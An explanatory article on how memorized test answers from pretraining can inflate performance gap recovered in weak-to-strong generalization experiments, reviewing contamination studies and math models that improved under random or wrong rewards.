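# How memorized answers inflate performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments

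## What a weak-to-strong experiment measures

In weak-to-strong generalization, a large language model learns from a smaller one and becomes more accurate than its teacher, as often happens. Researchers study this effect because they expect that people will later have to supervise AI systems that outperform them. The usual experiment trains a strong model, the student, on a weak model's answers. The result is usually scored by performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's improvement over the weak model divided by the improvement of a strong model trained on correct answers.

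PGR can come out too high because of what the strong model learned before the experiment. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, much of it from the internet. If that text included the test questions with their answers, the model can repeat those answers whatever its weak teacher taught it, which raises PGR even though the teaching achieved nothing. Where memorized answers could affect the score depends on the details of the experiment.

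### A small model in place of a human

Companies steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes the highly rated behaviour more common. The method needs raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI paper that founded this line of work, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when the raters can't. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

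Testing this directly is difficult. In 2023 no broadly superhuman model existed, and even with one, there would be no answer key for outputs that no human can judge, so nobody could measure how well the supervision worked. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system, on a task with known correct answers. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, calls this "a simple analogy". The setup works with any pair of models and needs no human raters.

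Training rewards the student for matching the weak teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, so the student might be expected to do no better than its teacher. The hope is that the student already has the relevant skill. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal sense of whether code does what the user asked, so the teacher only needs to elicit that skill, not teach it. This hope is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what the student brings from pretraining, which also includes memorized answers.

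*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a student's success depends on pretraining. Yao and colleagues ran the experiment on hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students built from early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, and began to succeed only later in pretraining. Yao and colleagues link this change to the gradual development of the model's internal representations of concepts, and they report a robust correlation in support. But later snapshots have also been trained on more text, so the timing alone cannot show whether the improvement comes from better concepts or memorized answers.

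### Three models and a divided dataset

One of the 22 language datasets in the 2023 paper is SciQ, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. Burns and colleagues first converted every dataset to yes-or-no form. A question with several candidate answers became several question-answer pairs, each labeled 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and they aimed to keep as many wrong pairs as right ones for each question. They then split the dataset in half, keeping all pairs from the same question together. They also held out a separate test set.

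The researchers first create the weak supervisor by finetuning a small pretrained model (training it a little further) on the first half, using the correct labels. The weak supervisor then predicts the labels of the second half, which it has not trained on. These predictions, the weak labels, are probabilities, so a pair might get 0.7 instead of a yes, and some favor the wrong answer.

The strong student is a larger pretrained model. The researchers finetune it on the second half using only the weak labels, so it learns the supervisor's mistakes too. In the language experiments, Burns and colleagues also used weak labels to decide when to stop training, by tracking the student's agreement with those labels on held-out validation examples.

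For comparison, the researchers also finetune another copy of the larger model on ground-truth labels, called the strong ceiling. They then score all three models' answers on the test set against ground-truth labels. Half of the test pairs are right and half are wrong, so guessing scores 50%.

The precautions in this design are sensible, but they apply only to finetuning. Grouping pairs by question stops the supervisor from labelling questions it was trained on, and the separate test set keeps test answers out of the finetuning data. Neither precaution helps if the larger model was trained on test answers before the experiment began.

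### The score and its ceiling

PGR compares the three test accuracies:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test set right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the gap is 20 points, the student has closed 12 of them, and PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct labels would have. The open-source research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with open models, points out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 0. To score higher, the student has to imitate its supervisor imperfectly, even though its training rewards imitation.

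The formula leaves out the student's accuracy before it was finetuned on weak labels. If the larger model in the example could already get 72% without any finetuning, and training on the weak labels didn't change its accuracy, PGR would still be 0.6.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) does report the student's starting score, using 15 of the same language tasks and 12 pairs of open models. On average, the untrained student scored 75.1%, the weak supervisor 79.2%, the trained student 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 46%. The student started below its supervisor and finished above it, so the weak labels had some effect. They may have conveyed the task, or they may only have got the model to put answers it already had into the required format.

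PGR also means little when the gap is tiny. EleutherAI trained on 25 datasets and set aside four, including OpenBookQA, because the supervisor, student and ceiling were all close to perfect. PGR was positive on the other 21.

Burns and colleagues intend the ceiling to represent "everything the strong model knows" about the task. The conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) likens it to "parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge stored in the model's weights. The ceiling is an estimate more than a hard limit. On test items that the ceiling model got wrong and the weak supervisor got right, Goel and colleagues found that the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. They estimate that the attainable accuracy is about three points above the usual ceiling. More important here, memorized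 answers are also stored in the weights, and the definition of the ceiling doesn't separate them from answers the model can work out.

### The 2023 results

The founding paper used base models (pretrained only) from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. In the simplest version of the experiment, which the paper calls naive finetuning, the student trains on the weak labels with no additional techniques.

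Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on the language datasets with GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level supervisor. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and with the size of the student. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was only about 25%. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own answers, raised it to nearly 80%.

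Results were mixed in chess, where the student had to name the best first move in puzzles from the website lichess.org. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas in the language tasks it rose.

The student recovered the least of the gap in reward modeling, where the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred. It usually recovered roughly 10% and almost never more than 20%.

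The popular public benchmarks ranked highest and OpenAI's proprietary preference data ranked lowest. This is the order one would expect if recall were helping, since public benchmarks are copied around the web and private comparisons mostly aren't. But the order is not strong evidence of recall, because the tasks differ in many other ways. A rater's preference is not a fact in the way that the answer to a science question is, and the 2024 version suggests that base models may not represent the comparison task in a natural way. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the language and reward-modeling results as an open question.

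Researchers still use PGR, though these models are now old. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used it to grade research done by AI agents. On a chat-preference dataset, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same study, adds that the agents' most effective method gave no statistically significant improvement on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues also state that they made sure nobody could solve their datasets simply by memorizing pretraining data, so they evidently thought this possibility was worth ruling out.

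### Pretraining leakage and recalled labels

Burns and colleagues raised this problem in the founding paper and called it pretraining leakage. It occurs when the strong model's pretraining data contains, in some form, human-level answers to the experiment's task. They write that many of their tasks may have appeared in that data at least indirectly, through questions on online forums or slight reframings of the task. In 2023, for example, they thought it "highly likely" that the GPT-4 series' pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, which they softened to "likely" in the 2024 version. They warn in both versions that leakage could make the results "overly optimistic".

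They reason that a future superhuman model may never have been trained on superhuman answers to the questions that matter, because no human will have written them down. It may have acquired its abilities another way, such as through reinforcement learning, and these may be harder to draw out with weak labels than abilities people displayed in its training data. Leakage probably doesn't explain all weak-to-strong generalization, since an image experiment without leaked labels still produced it, but leakage could still have affected the language results.

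This broad concern covers both a model that has read a lot about photosynthesis and can therefore answer a new question on the subject, and a model that has seen the test question itself along with its answer. Human writing helped both models, but only the first has to work out its answer.

The narrower concern is retrieval, in which the strong model skips working out an answer and recalls a stored label instead. A test item is memorized if the strong model can recall its correct label from pretraining, and clean if the model cannot recall the label and must work it out. A model may well reason its way through a memorized item, so not every correct answer on a memorized item comes from retrieval. Turning questions into yes-or-no pairs does not prevent retrieval, because a model that remembers the right option for a question can label every pair made from it.

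The two concerns need separate treatment because leakage in the broad sense can raise a score even when the model has memorized none of the test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, 2026) found that the Olmo training corpus contains reworded equivalents of every test item in the coding benchmark MBPP. Finetuning on such duplicates raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on other, held-out items of the same benchmark. Recalling the held-out labels cannot explain this gain.

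Recall in the strict sense is fairly easy to produce in the laboratory. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models whose pretraining data included copies of the test set of the mathematics benchmark MATH. Models trained on more copies scored higher on the original test, but on two modified versions, the contaminated models scored only as well as uncontaminated ones.

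Contamination also occurs in models that people download. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test in which a base model answers one benchmark question and keeps writing, while the researchers check whether it produces other test questions that weren't in its input. They count an item only if the question, options and answer all match. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, which is among the 22 datasets of the 2023 paper. Three other models reproduced none of it, and none of the four reproduced any of HellaSwag or PIQA, which are also among the 22. A zero on this test is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model might recall a label without being able to recite the whole item.

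None of this shows how much GPT-4 recalled in 2023, and the published scores don't either. Goel and colleagues found that the student correctly answered 71.9% of the test items that the weak supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. They interpret this as successful elicitation, and it may be, but a student reciting memorized labels would produce the same result. It is therefore unclear how much of a reported PGR could be recall.

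## How a student with memorized labels overrules its teacher

Recall can only raise PGR if it survives finetuning on weak labels, and it may not. The model usually memorizes an answer in words during pretraining, but the experiment requires a yes or a no. The model learns to answer in that form from the labels of a supervisor that is often wrong.

### One question from pretraining to the test

In an invented example in the style of SciQ, a quiz website asks which organelle makes most of a cell's ATP, gives four options and marks "mitochondrion" as correct. A model that sees enough copies of this page in pretraining learns to predict "mitochondrion" as the most likely continuation from the text of the question alone. It could do this even if it could answer no other question about cells.

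A model seems to link a question to its answer only when the two appear together in pretraining. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested models on coding tasks whose inputs and outputs had appeared in pretraining either as matching pairs or separately. Matching pairs raised scores significantly, at least in models tested directly after pretraining, but separate exposure never did. If science questions work the same way, a model pretrained on one page with the question but not its answer, and another with an article about mitochondria, has domain knowledge but no stored label.

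The experiment then pairs the question once with "mitochondrion", labeled 1, and once with a wrong option, such as "ribosome", labeled 0. The website didn't contain these labels, so to use a memorized answer, the model has to recall it, compare it with the candidate and output whether the two match. Burns and colleagues replaced the model's final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a two-output layer initialized from the weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Before finetuning, the student's answer is therefore roughly the base model's preference between those two tokens, which may have little to do with whether the candidate is right.

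Finetuning teaches the student to turn its recalled answers into labels. The student goes through the weakly labeled training pairs at most twice. Most of the labels are correct, so the student can fit most of them by outputting 1 when the candidate matches its recalled answer and 0 otherwise.

When the ribosome pair comes up in the test, the student recalls "mitochondrion", which doesn't match, and outputs 0. The supervisor would have accepted the pair, so this is an override, and it adds one correct answer to the student's score. The student learned from the weak labels to answer in 0s and 1s, but it learned nothing about cells from them and nothing that would help with a question whose answer nobody has written down.

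### Wrong labels in training, no labels at the test

When a whole dataset leaks, the student may recall answers to the training questions too, and there a recalled answer can clash with a weak label. Suppose the ribosome pair had landed in the training half and the supervisor had given it a probability of 0.7 of being right. The student, recalling the true answer, gives it 0.05. The usual training loss for a weak label w and a student prediction p is the cross-entropy

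L = −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

and its derivative with respect to the student's raw score (before the conversion to a probability) is simply p − w. Here that is −0.65, so training pushes the student toward "yes" with a strength of 0.65. A hard label of 1 would push with a strength of 0.95, and would go on pushing until the student was certain. The soft label stops pushing once the student reaches 0.7.

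Soft labels thus do less than hard labels to train the student away from recalled answers, especially where the supervisor was unsure. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, so a label of 0.6 favors the wrong answer about 40% of the time and a label of 0.95 only about 5% of the time. The labels most likely to be wrong therefore also have the weakest effect on the student.

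The student also can't treat each pair separately, because the same weights handle all of them. If the supervisor is right about 70% of the training pairs, the rule "output 1 if the candidate matches the recalled answer" agrees with 70% of the labels. If the supervisor's errors have nothing in common that the student can detect, the best it can do with a general rule is to lower its confidence, outputting about 0.7 instead of nearly 1. This doesn't reduce its accuracy, since 0.7 still counts as a yes. To fit the labels more closely, it would have to memorize the errors one by one, and two passes through the data leave little time for that.

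The student never sees weak labels for the test items, so it was never trained directly against the answers it recalls for them. Finetuning only has to have taught it the format, and large models need little help with that. Burns and colleagues compared finetuning with a prompt containing five labeled examples on seven language tasks, and for the largest models the prompt was competitive on many of them. They suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than it helps finetuning. In an extreme case from reinforcement learning, some math models improved even though the rewards were wrong.

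However, the labels probably do more than convey the format. Accuracy was lower when the five examples had weak labels instead of correct ones. With so few examples, one or two wrong labels may obscure the task, so this result is weak evidence about training on thousands of pairs. It does suggest that a bad enough supervisor can keep a capable student from performing as well as it could.

It may also matter which half of the dataset leaked. If only the test items leaked, recall is useless during finetuning, so finetuning doesn't particularly encourage the student to compare candidates with recalled answers. Recall might still help at test time, since a model that assigns high probability to "mitochondrion" after the question presumably processes that candidate differently from "ribosome", but the case that it helps is weaker than when both halves leaked.

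The supervisor's mistakes can still affect the student's test answers indirectly. For example, the supervisor may tend to accept any option that sounds technical. If the student learns this habit in training, it will apply it to test items too, and the habit may outweigh the recalled answer. How often this happens depends largely on how easy the supervisor's errors are to learn.

### Errors that are easy or hard to copy

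Burns and colleagues measured copying through student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which both models give the same answer. In a yes-or-no task, a student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Any agreement beyond that means the student shares some of the supervisor's errors.

If a supervisor gets 60 of 100 test pairs right and a student gets 72, the student might have overruled the supervisor on 20 of its 40 mistakes and 8 of its 60 correct answers. The student's gain is the number of good overrides minus the number of bad ones, so its score is 60 + 20 − 8 = 72. The two models agree on 52 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so agreement is 72%, well above the supervisor's accuracy of 60%.

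With naive finetuning, students agreed with their supervisors at consistently high rates in all three of Burns and colleagues' settings. These rates were often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students did copy errors. Surprisingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially on items the supervisor got wrong, even though larger models have more capacity to fit whatever labels they train on. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data.

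Recall isn't needed to explain why larger students agree less with their teacher. Larger models generally memorize more, which would produce this pattern, but they are also better at working answers out. Agreement also fell with student size in reward modeling, where the students are unlikely to have memorized the private labels.

To see whether the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment on SciQ. They froze a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and used its activations as a list of numerical features for each question-answer pair. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only the first n features on the list, with n between 10 and 1,000. The student was a linear classifier that could use all the features, so it could reproduce any supervisor perfectly. The student barely improved on its supervisor, and the two agreed much more often than the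 supervisor was right.

Next they replaced the supervisors' errors with random ones, by flipping correct labels at random until the labels were exactly as inaccurate as before. This time the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of the supervisor with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, having removed the random errors and kept the ones it could imitate.

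Burns and colleagues also finetuned full models on weak labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of error, such as wrong labels on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the items the ceiling model was least confident about. PGR varied widely across these kinds of error. When a simple feature like length predicted the errors, students learned them much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

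In the version of the experiment most relevant to recall, Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor trivial to copy by adding its answer to every prompt and asking the student for its own. Average PGR for naive finetuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The students came from the same pretrained family and were tested on the same public benchmarks as before, so any labels they had memorized were still available when finetuning began, but they followed the supervisor anyway. If recall contributed to the original scores, it did so only because the supervisor was hard to copy.

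This affects how to interpret a high PGR. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be good at predicting what humans will think and say, because they will have read so much human text. Such models may find a human supervisor's mistakes about as easy to copy as a verdict in the prompt. Memorized answers, and anything else the student knows, would then help less than they do in today's experiments.

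### Stored labels that the model does not use

A model can store a label and still not use it after finetuning. The clearest evidence comes from Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*. They mixed a labeled dataset into the pretraining text of BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words, so that the model would read a movie-review sentence followed by its sentiment grade. They included the training items and a random half of the test items. They then finetuned the model on the training items with correct labels and tested it on both halves of the test set. Because the split was random, any difference in performance between the halves must come from the exposure or from chance.

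Before finetuning, they masked the label, asked the model to fill it in, and subtracted its accuracy on unseen items from its accuracy on seen ones. They call this difference *mem*. Their second measurement, *expl* (for exploitation), is the same difference in accuracy on the actual task after finetuning. *Mem* measures whether the label is stored, and *expl* measures how much retrieval raises the score.

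Both *mem* and *expl* grew with repetition. When each item of SST-5, a dataset with five sentiment grades, appeared 200 times in a corpus with only 60 million tokens of Wikipedia text, *mem* reached 60 percentage points and *expl* almost 40. With 100 copies and 600 million tokens, *mem* was 15 points and *expl* less than one, so the model had stored many labels but made almost no use of them after finetuning. Magar and Schwartz found no exploitation when *mem* was 10 points or less, and they conclude that "memorization does not guarantee exploitation".

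Exploitation also depended on when the model saw the labels during pretraining. Labels seen in the first third led to the most exploitation, up to 17 points. Labels seen in the last third led to none, even though the model could still fill them in fairly well. Part of the reason is that the learning rate falls during pretraining, so late examples change the weights less. With a constant learning rate, late exposure led to more exploitation, and the model filled in the labels more accurately.

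In the early-exposure runs, *expl* was higher than *mem*. After finetuning, the models used labels that they had failed to produce when prompted directly. So *mem* is a lower bound on what a model has stored, and a model that can't recite an answer may still benefit from having seen it.

Even the random seed for finetuning affected the amount of exploitation. Of the three seeds that led to the most exploitation, two were also among the three worst on unseen items. Some runs seem to learn the task while others rely on stored labels, but ten seeds are too few to be confident about this.

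These figures don't transfer directly to weak-to-strong experiments. BERT is tiny by current standards, and masking hides only about 15% of tokens, so a label that appears 100 times in the corpus is a prediction target only about 15 times. GPT-style models predict every token and probably store more labels. But exploitation should be harder in weak-to-strong experiments, because weak labels often contradict the stored ones, while the correct labels that Magar and Schwartz used for finetuning never do.

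### How much further training recall survives

A student that trains long enough on weak labels will lose its advantage, whatever produced it. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, a student fitting the weak labels would end up imitating its supervisor perfectly. Their students moved toward imitation quickly. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its test accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

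To estimate how much performance the students lost by training to the end, they "cheated" by stopping when accuracy on the true test labels was highest. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than the legitimate method of stopping based on the weak labels. The legitimate method therefore recovered only about a third of the loss. Partway through training, the students had given correct answers that they later unlearned.

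This rise and fall can occur without memorization. Yao and colleagues reproduced it in a simulation on random numerical data, which contained no questions to memorize. Their simulated student started with a good approximation of the right direction, overtook its supervisor, and then slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's level of error as it fitted the supervisor's bias. The drift therefore shows that training on weak labels can destroy an advantage, but not that the advantage came from recalling memorized labels.

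Isolating the effect of recall requires models whose exposure to the test items is known. Yang and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, with or without the test items. Before any finetuning, the contaminated model scored 34.8 on a measure of overlap with the reference code when translating Java into C#, while the clean model scored 21.0. After finetuning on correct examples, both scored 30.9.

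That finetuning was heavy, though. The model went through 10,300 examples 50 times, or about 515,000 example presentations. When Yang and colleagues used only 500 examples, the contaminated model stayed ahead in almost all settings for up to 5 passes, or 2,500 presentations, and then gradually lost its lead. Burns and colleagues had about 13,000 weakly labeled pairs in their synthetic SciQ experiment. Two passes through those pairs make 26,000 presentations, about ten times the 2,500 and a twentieth of the 515,000. The comparison is crude because the models and tasks are very different, but ordinary weak-to-strong finetuning seems to fall in the range where the student may or may not still recall memorized labels.

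Two studies from 2026 followed contamination through further training in more modern models, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four open models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They inserted five copies of the test sets of GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks) near the start, then trained on more than 23 billion tokens of other text. Scores on the leaked tests jumped, then fell back almost to those of clean models, so an audit at that point would have found little or no sign of contamination.

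Then they finetuned both versions of each model on the benchmarks' own training problems, which contained no test items. The gap came back, exceeding 2 points in almost every comparison and reaching 4 in the smallest model. Supervised finetuning, which trains on worked solutions, raised the contaminated models' advantage only on the leaked benchmarks, not on similar unleaked ones, and this effect was stronger in larger models. The gaps are small, and the error bars don't cover variation between training runs. But the pattern fits well with the account above, in which finetuning on other items in the right format can bring back answers that seemed lost. The leaked copies used the same prompt as the evaluation, which presumably helped.

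The other study is a later version of the one in which models pretrained on copies of the MATH test set lost their advantage on modified problems. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) also finetuned their models on the MATH training set. For models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, finetuning lowered the loss on the test problems, meaning that the models assigned higher probability to the correct solutions. At 10 copies it had no effect, and above 10 it raised the loss. In their words, finetuning was "overwriting memorized test problems". It usually lowered the loss on modified problems that the models had never seen, so the models were getting slightly better at mathematics while forgetting memorized solutions.

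Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to method, since they contaminated models from the start of pretraining, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim added the test items to existing models. The number of copies probably matters too, because five is in the range where Schaeffer and colleagues also found that finetuning helped. The studies also made different comparisons. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with clean ones after finetuning both, while Schaeffer and colleagues compared each finetuned model with the same model before finetuning, so a contaminated model could get worse by the second measure and still beat a clean one by the first.

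The overwriting result may also not apply to weak-to-strong experiments because the tasks require different amounts of recall. A model that recalls a MATH solution has to reproduce a long string of tokens, and one early mistake can ruin the rest. On a yes-or-no item, the model only has to make the right output slightly more probable than the wrong one, so a memory too faint to produce a whole solution might still be enough. However, the weak-to-strong format differs from anything the model read in pretraining, and recall often fails when the format changes.

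Training on unrelated text also weakens recall, but may not erase it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran many pretraining experiments inside a single training run, and one of them tracked leaked benchmark questions. It reports that most of the model's advantage on those questions faded as pretraining continued. But for questions that had appeared 144 times, a statistically significant effect remained after further training on five times the amount of data usually considered optimal for the model's size. Popular benchmark questions may well appear that often on the web.

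### Overruling a teacher without a stored answer

A model can overrule a wrong label because it recalls the correct one, or because it has learned the general rule from the other labels and the wrong one doesn't fit. The second is the main rival explanation, and there is good evidence that it happens.

In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) finetuned BERT to pick out the names of people, places and organizations in text, after scrambling up to half of the training labels at random. Training went through three phases. First the model learned the general pattern. Then its performance levelled off for several passes through the data, while it ignored the scrambled labels and gave the correct ones. It started to memorize the errors only in the third phase. When training stopped in the middle phase, scrambling 30% of the labels lowered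 validation performance by just 0.9%.

Pretraining was essential here too, since a model with the same design but random starting weights had no such middle phase. This doesn't imply that BERT had stored the labels, because recognizing "Geneva" as a place in a particular sentence requires knowing how place names are used, which BERT can learn from Wikipedia without any labels.

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) ruled out the possibility that some of the answers had leaked by training small models from scratch, mostly on four-digit addition. In 5% of the training sums, every digit of the answer was wrong. For example, a model might see 3012 + 2473 = 7143 and never see the correct total, 5485. After 4,000 training steps, the models gave the correct answer to nearly 100% of these mislabeled sums. (Du and colleagues scored only the first digit of the answer, which they found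 largely determined the rest.) After about 5,000 steps, the models began to memorize the wrong answers.

In the first stage, these models had no stored answers to retrieve, but they had learned to add, and they overruled their labels almost every time. After they had memorized the wrong totals, their middle layers still computed the correct totals in about half the cases, but the final layer replaced these with the memorized ones.

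Both experiments used random errors, which are the easiest kind for a student to correct, and Du and colleagues limited them to at most 10% of labels. Weak supervisors make many more errors, and their errors follow patterns. The SciQ experiment with linear classifiers suggests that general learning removes random errors but not those the student can learn to imitate. So a student may not correct a weak supervisor as easily as BERT corrected scrambled labels.

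Students do correct some of a real weak model's mistakes, though. In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The students were built on DINO models, which were pretrained on images without class labels. The better student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. The students' pretraining had given them good image representations, which made the correct categories easier to learn than AlexNet's mistakes.

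*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how this could happen in language models. The student has already learned a difficult skill from pretraining on many different tasks, and it learns an easier, specialized skill from the teacher's imperfect labels while keeping the difficult one. Too much training on those labels can make it forget the difficult skill. That skill is a general ability rather than a memorized answer, but long training can make a student forget either.

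The checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues suggests something similar. They tested how well a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept, such as harmlessness, from a model's internal activations at each stage of pretraining. In one pairing of model and dataset, the classifier's performance accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance, and it was a better predictor than pretraining loss. The more natural explanation seems to be that the model had learned general concepts, though a linear classifier could in principle also pick up traces of memorized labels.

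Almost everything that helps recall also helps general learning. Both do better when the student makes few passes through the data and the teacher's errors are hard to copy, and both probably improve with the size of the student. They can also work together on the same item, as when a student answers a cell biology question using both a faint memory of the answer and a decent understanding of the subject. Overrides alone, however many, therefore don't show that the student retrieved memorized answers.

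The two explanations come apart on a new question about cells, where remembering the quiz website gives the student no particular advantage.

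## Math models that improved under wrong rewards

Researchers have made a similar comparison with math models. They trained models on random or wrong rewards, then tested them on new problems and on problems the models may have memorized. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them, usually giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

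Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checker with much worse sources of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from 2024, and tested it on MATH-500, which is 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points from 49.4%, but rewarding answers by coin flip still raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. The coin-flip and wrong-label rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

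The coin flip is the clearer case because the wrong labels, unlike the coin flip, contained some information. They were the model's own most common answers to problems it usually got wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these labels were close to the correct answers, and that the model could match one only by stating a readable final answer.

### How a coin flip can change a model

Shao and colleagues think random rewards don't cancel out, even though they favor good and bad answers equally often, because GRPO, the training algorithm, limits how much an update can change the probability of each token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can hit the limit at 0.4 or at 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit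 is 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit can affect it, and the net effect is to push its probability up. Random rewards would then reinforce whatever the model already strongly favors. Shao and colleagues think this is mainly a way of reasoning, while Wu and colleagues think it is memorized answers.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that the limit explains the gains. When they trained the same model, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and scores often rose when they removed it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left scores flat under simpler algorithms but could raise or lower them considerably under GRPO and the related PPO. So the choice of algorithm matters, but neither result shows what the training reinforces.

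### Reciting the rest of the problem

Wu and colleagues tested whether Qwen's training data included the test problems by giving the model only the beginning of each one. They counted how often it reproduced the rest of the problem exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Given only the first 40%, Qwen still reproduced the rest of 39.2% of the problems. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, which is newer than the model, Qwen completed none of the problems when given the first 60%.

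| Model and benchmark | Rest of problem reproduced from first 60% | Correct answer from first 60% | Correct answer from whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MinervaMath | 0.4% | 2.9% | 14.7% |

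The completion rate is better evidence of memorization than the answers are. Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given them whole, so its low score on partial problems is weak evidence about whether it had memorized them. Qwen solved only 7% of the complete LiveMathBench problems, so it could hardly have done well on partial ones. But a model can recite a problem without being good at math, and it is hard to see how Qwen could have completed the text of over half the MATH-500 problems without having seen many of them in training.

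But a model may have seen a question without storing its answer. If it recites the rest of a problem, it then has the whole problem in its context and can solve it in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues found coherent reasoning in Qwen's correct continuations, along with Python code that it couldn't run. They suggest that its training data included worked solutions. This is plausible, but a capable model might write similar reasoning and code after completing the question, without having seen a solution.

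### Arithmetic that nobody had published

Wu and colleagues next wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, which builds random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones. The answers often have many decimals, so a strict checker would almost never have given a reward. They used a graded reward instead, which for a model's answer a and the correct answer b is

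r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 99 loses 0.5 for being a whole unit off and 0.005 for being 1% off, and earns 0.495.

Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong labels gave at best small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and the gains faded on ten-step problems. When Wu and colleagues inverted the correct rewards, performance collapsed. They conclude that contamination explains the MATH-500 gains, because if Qwen's mathematical ability were the reason, wrong rewards should have helped on these problems too.

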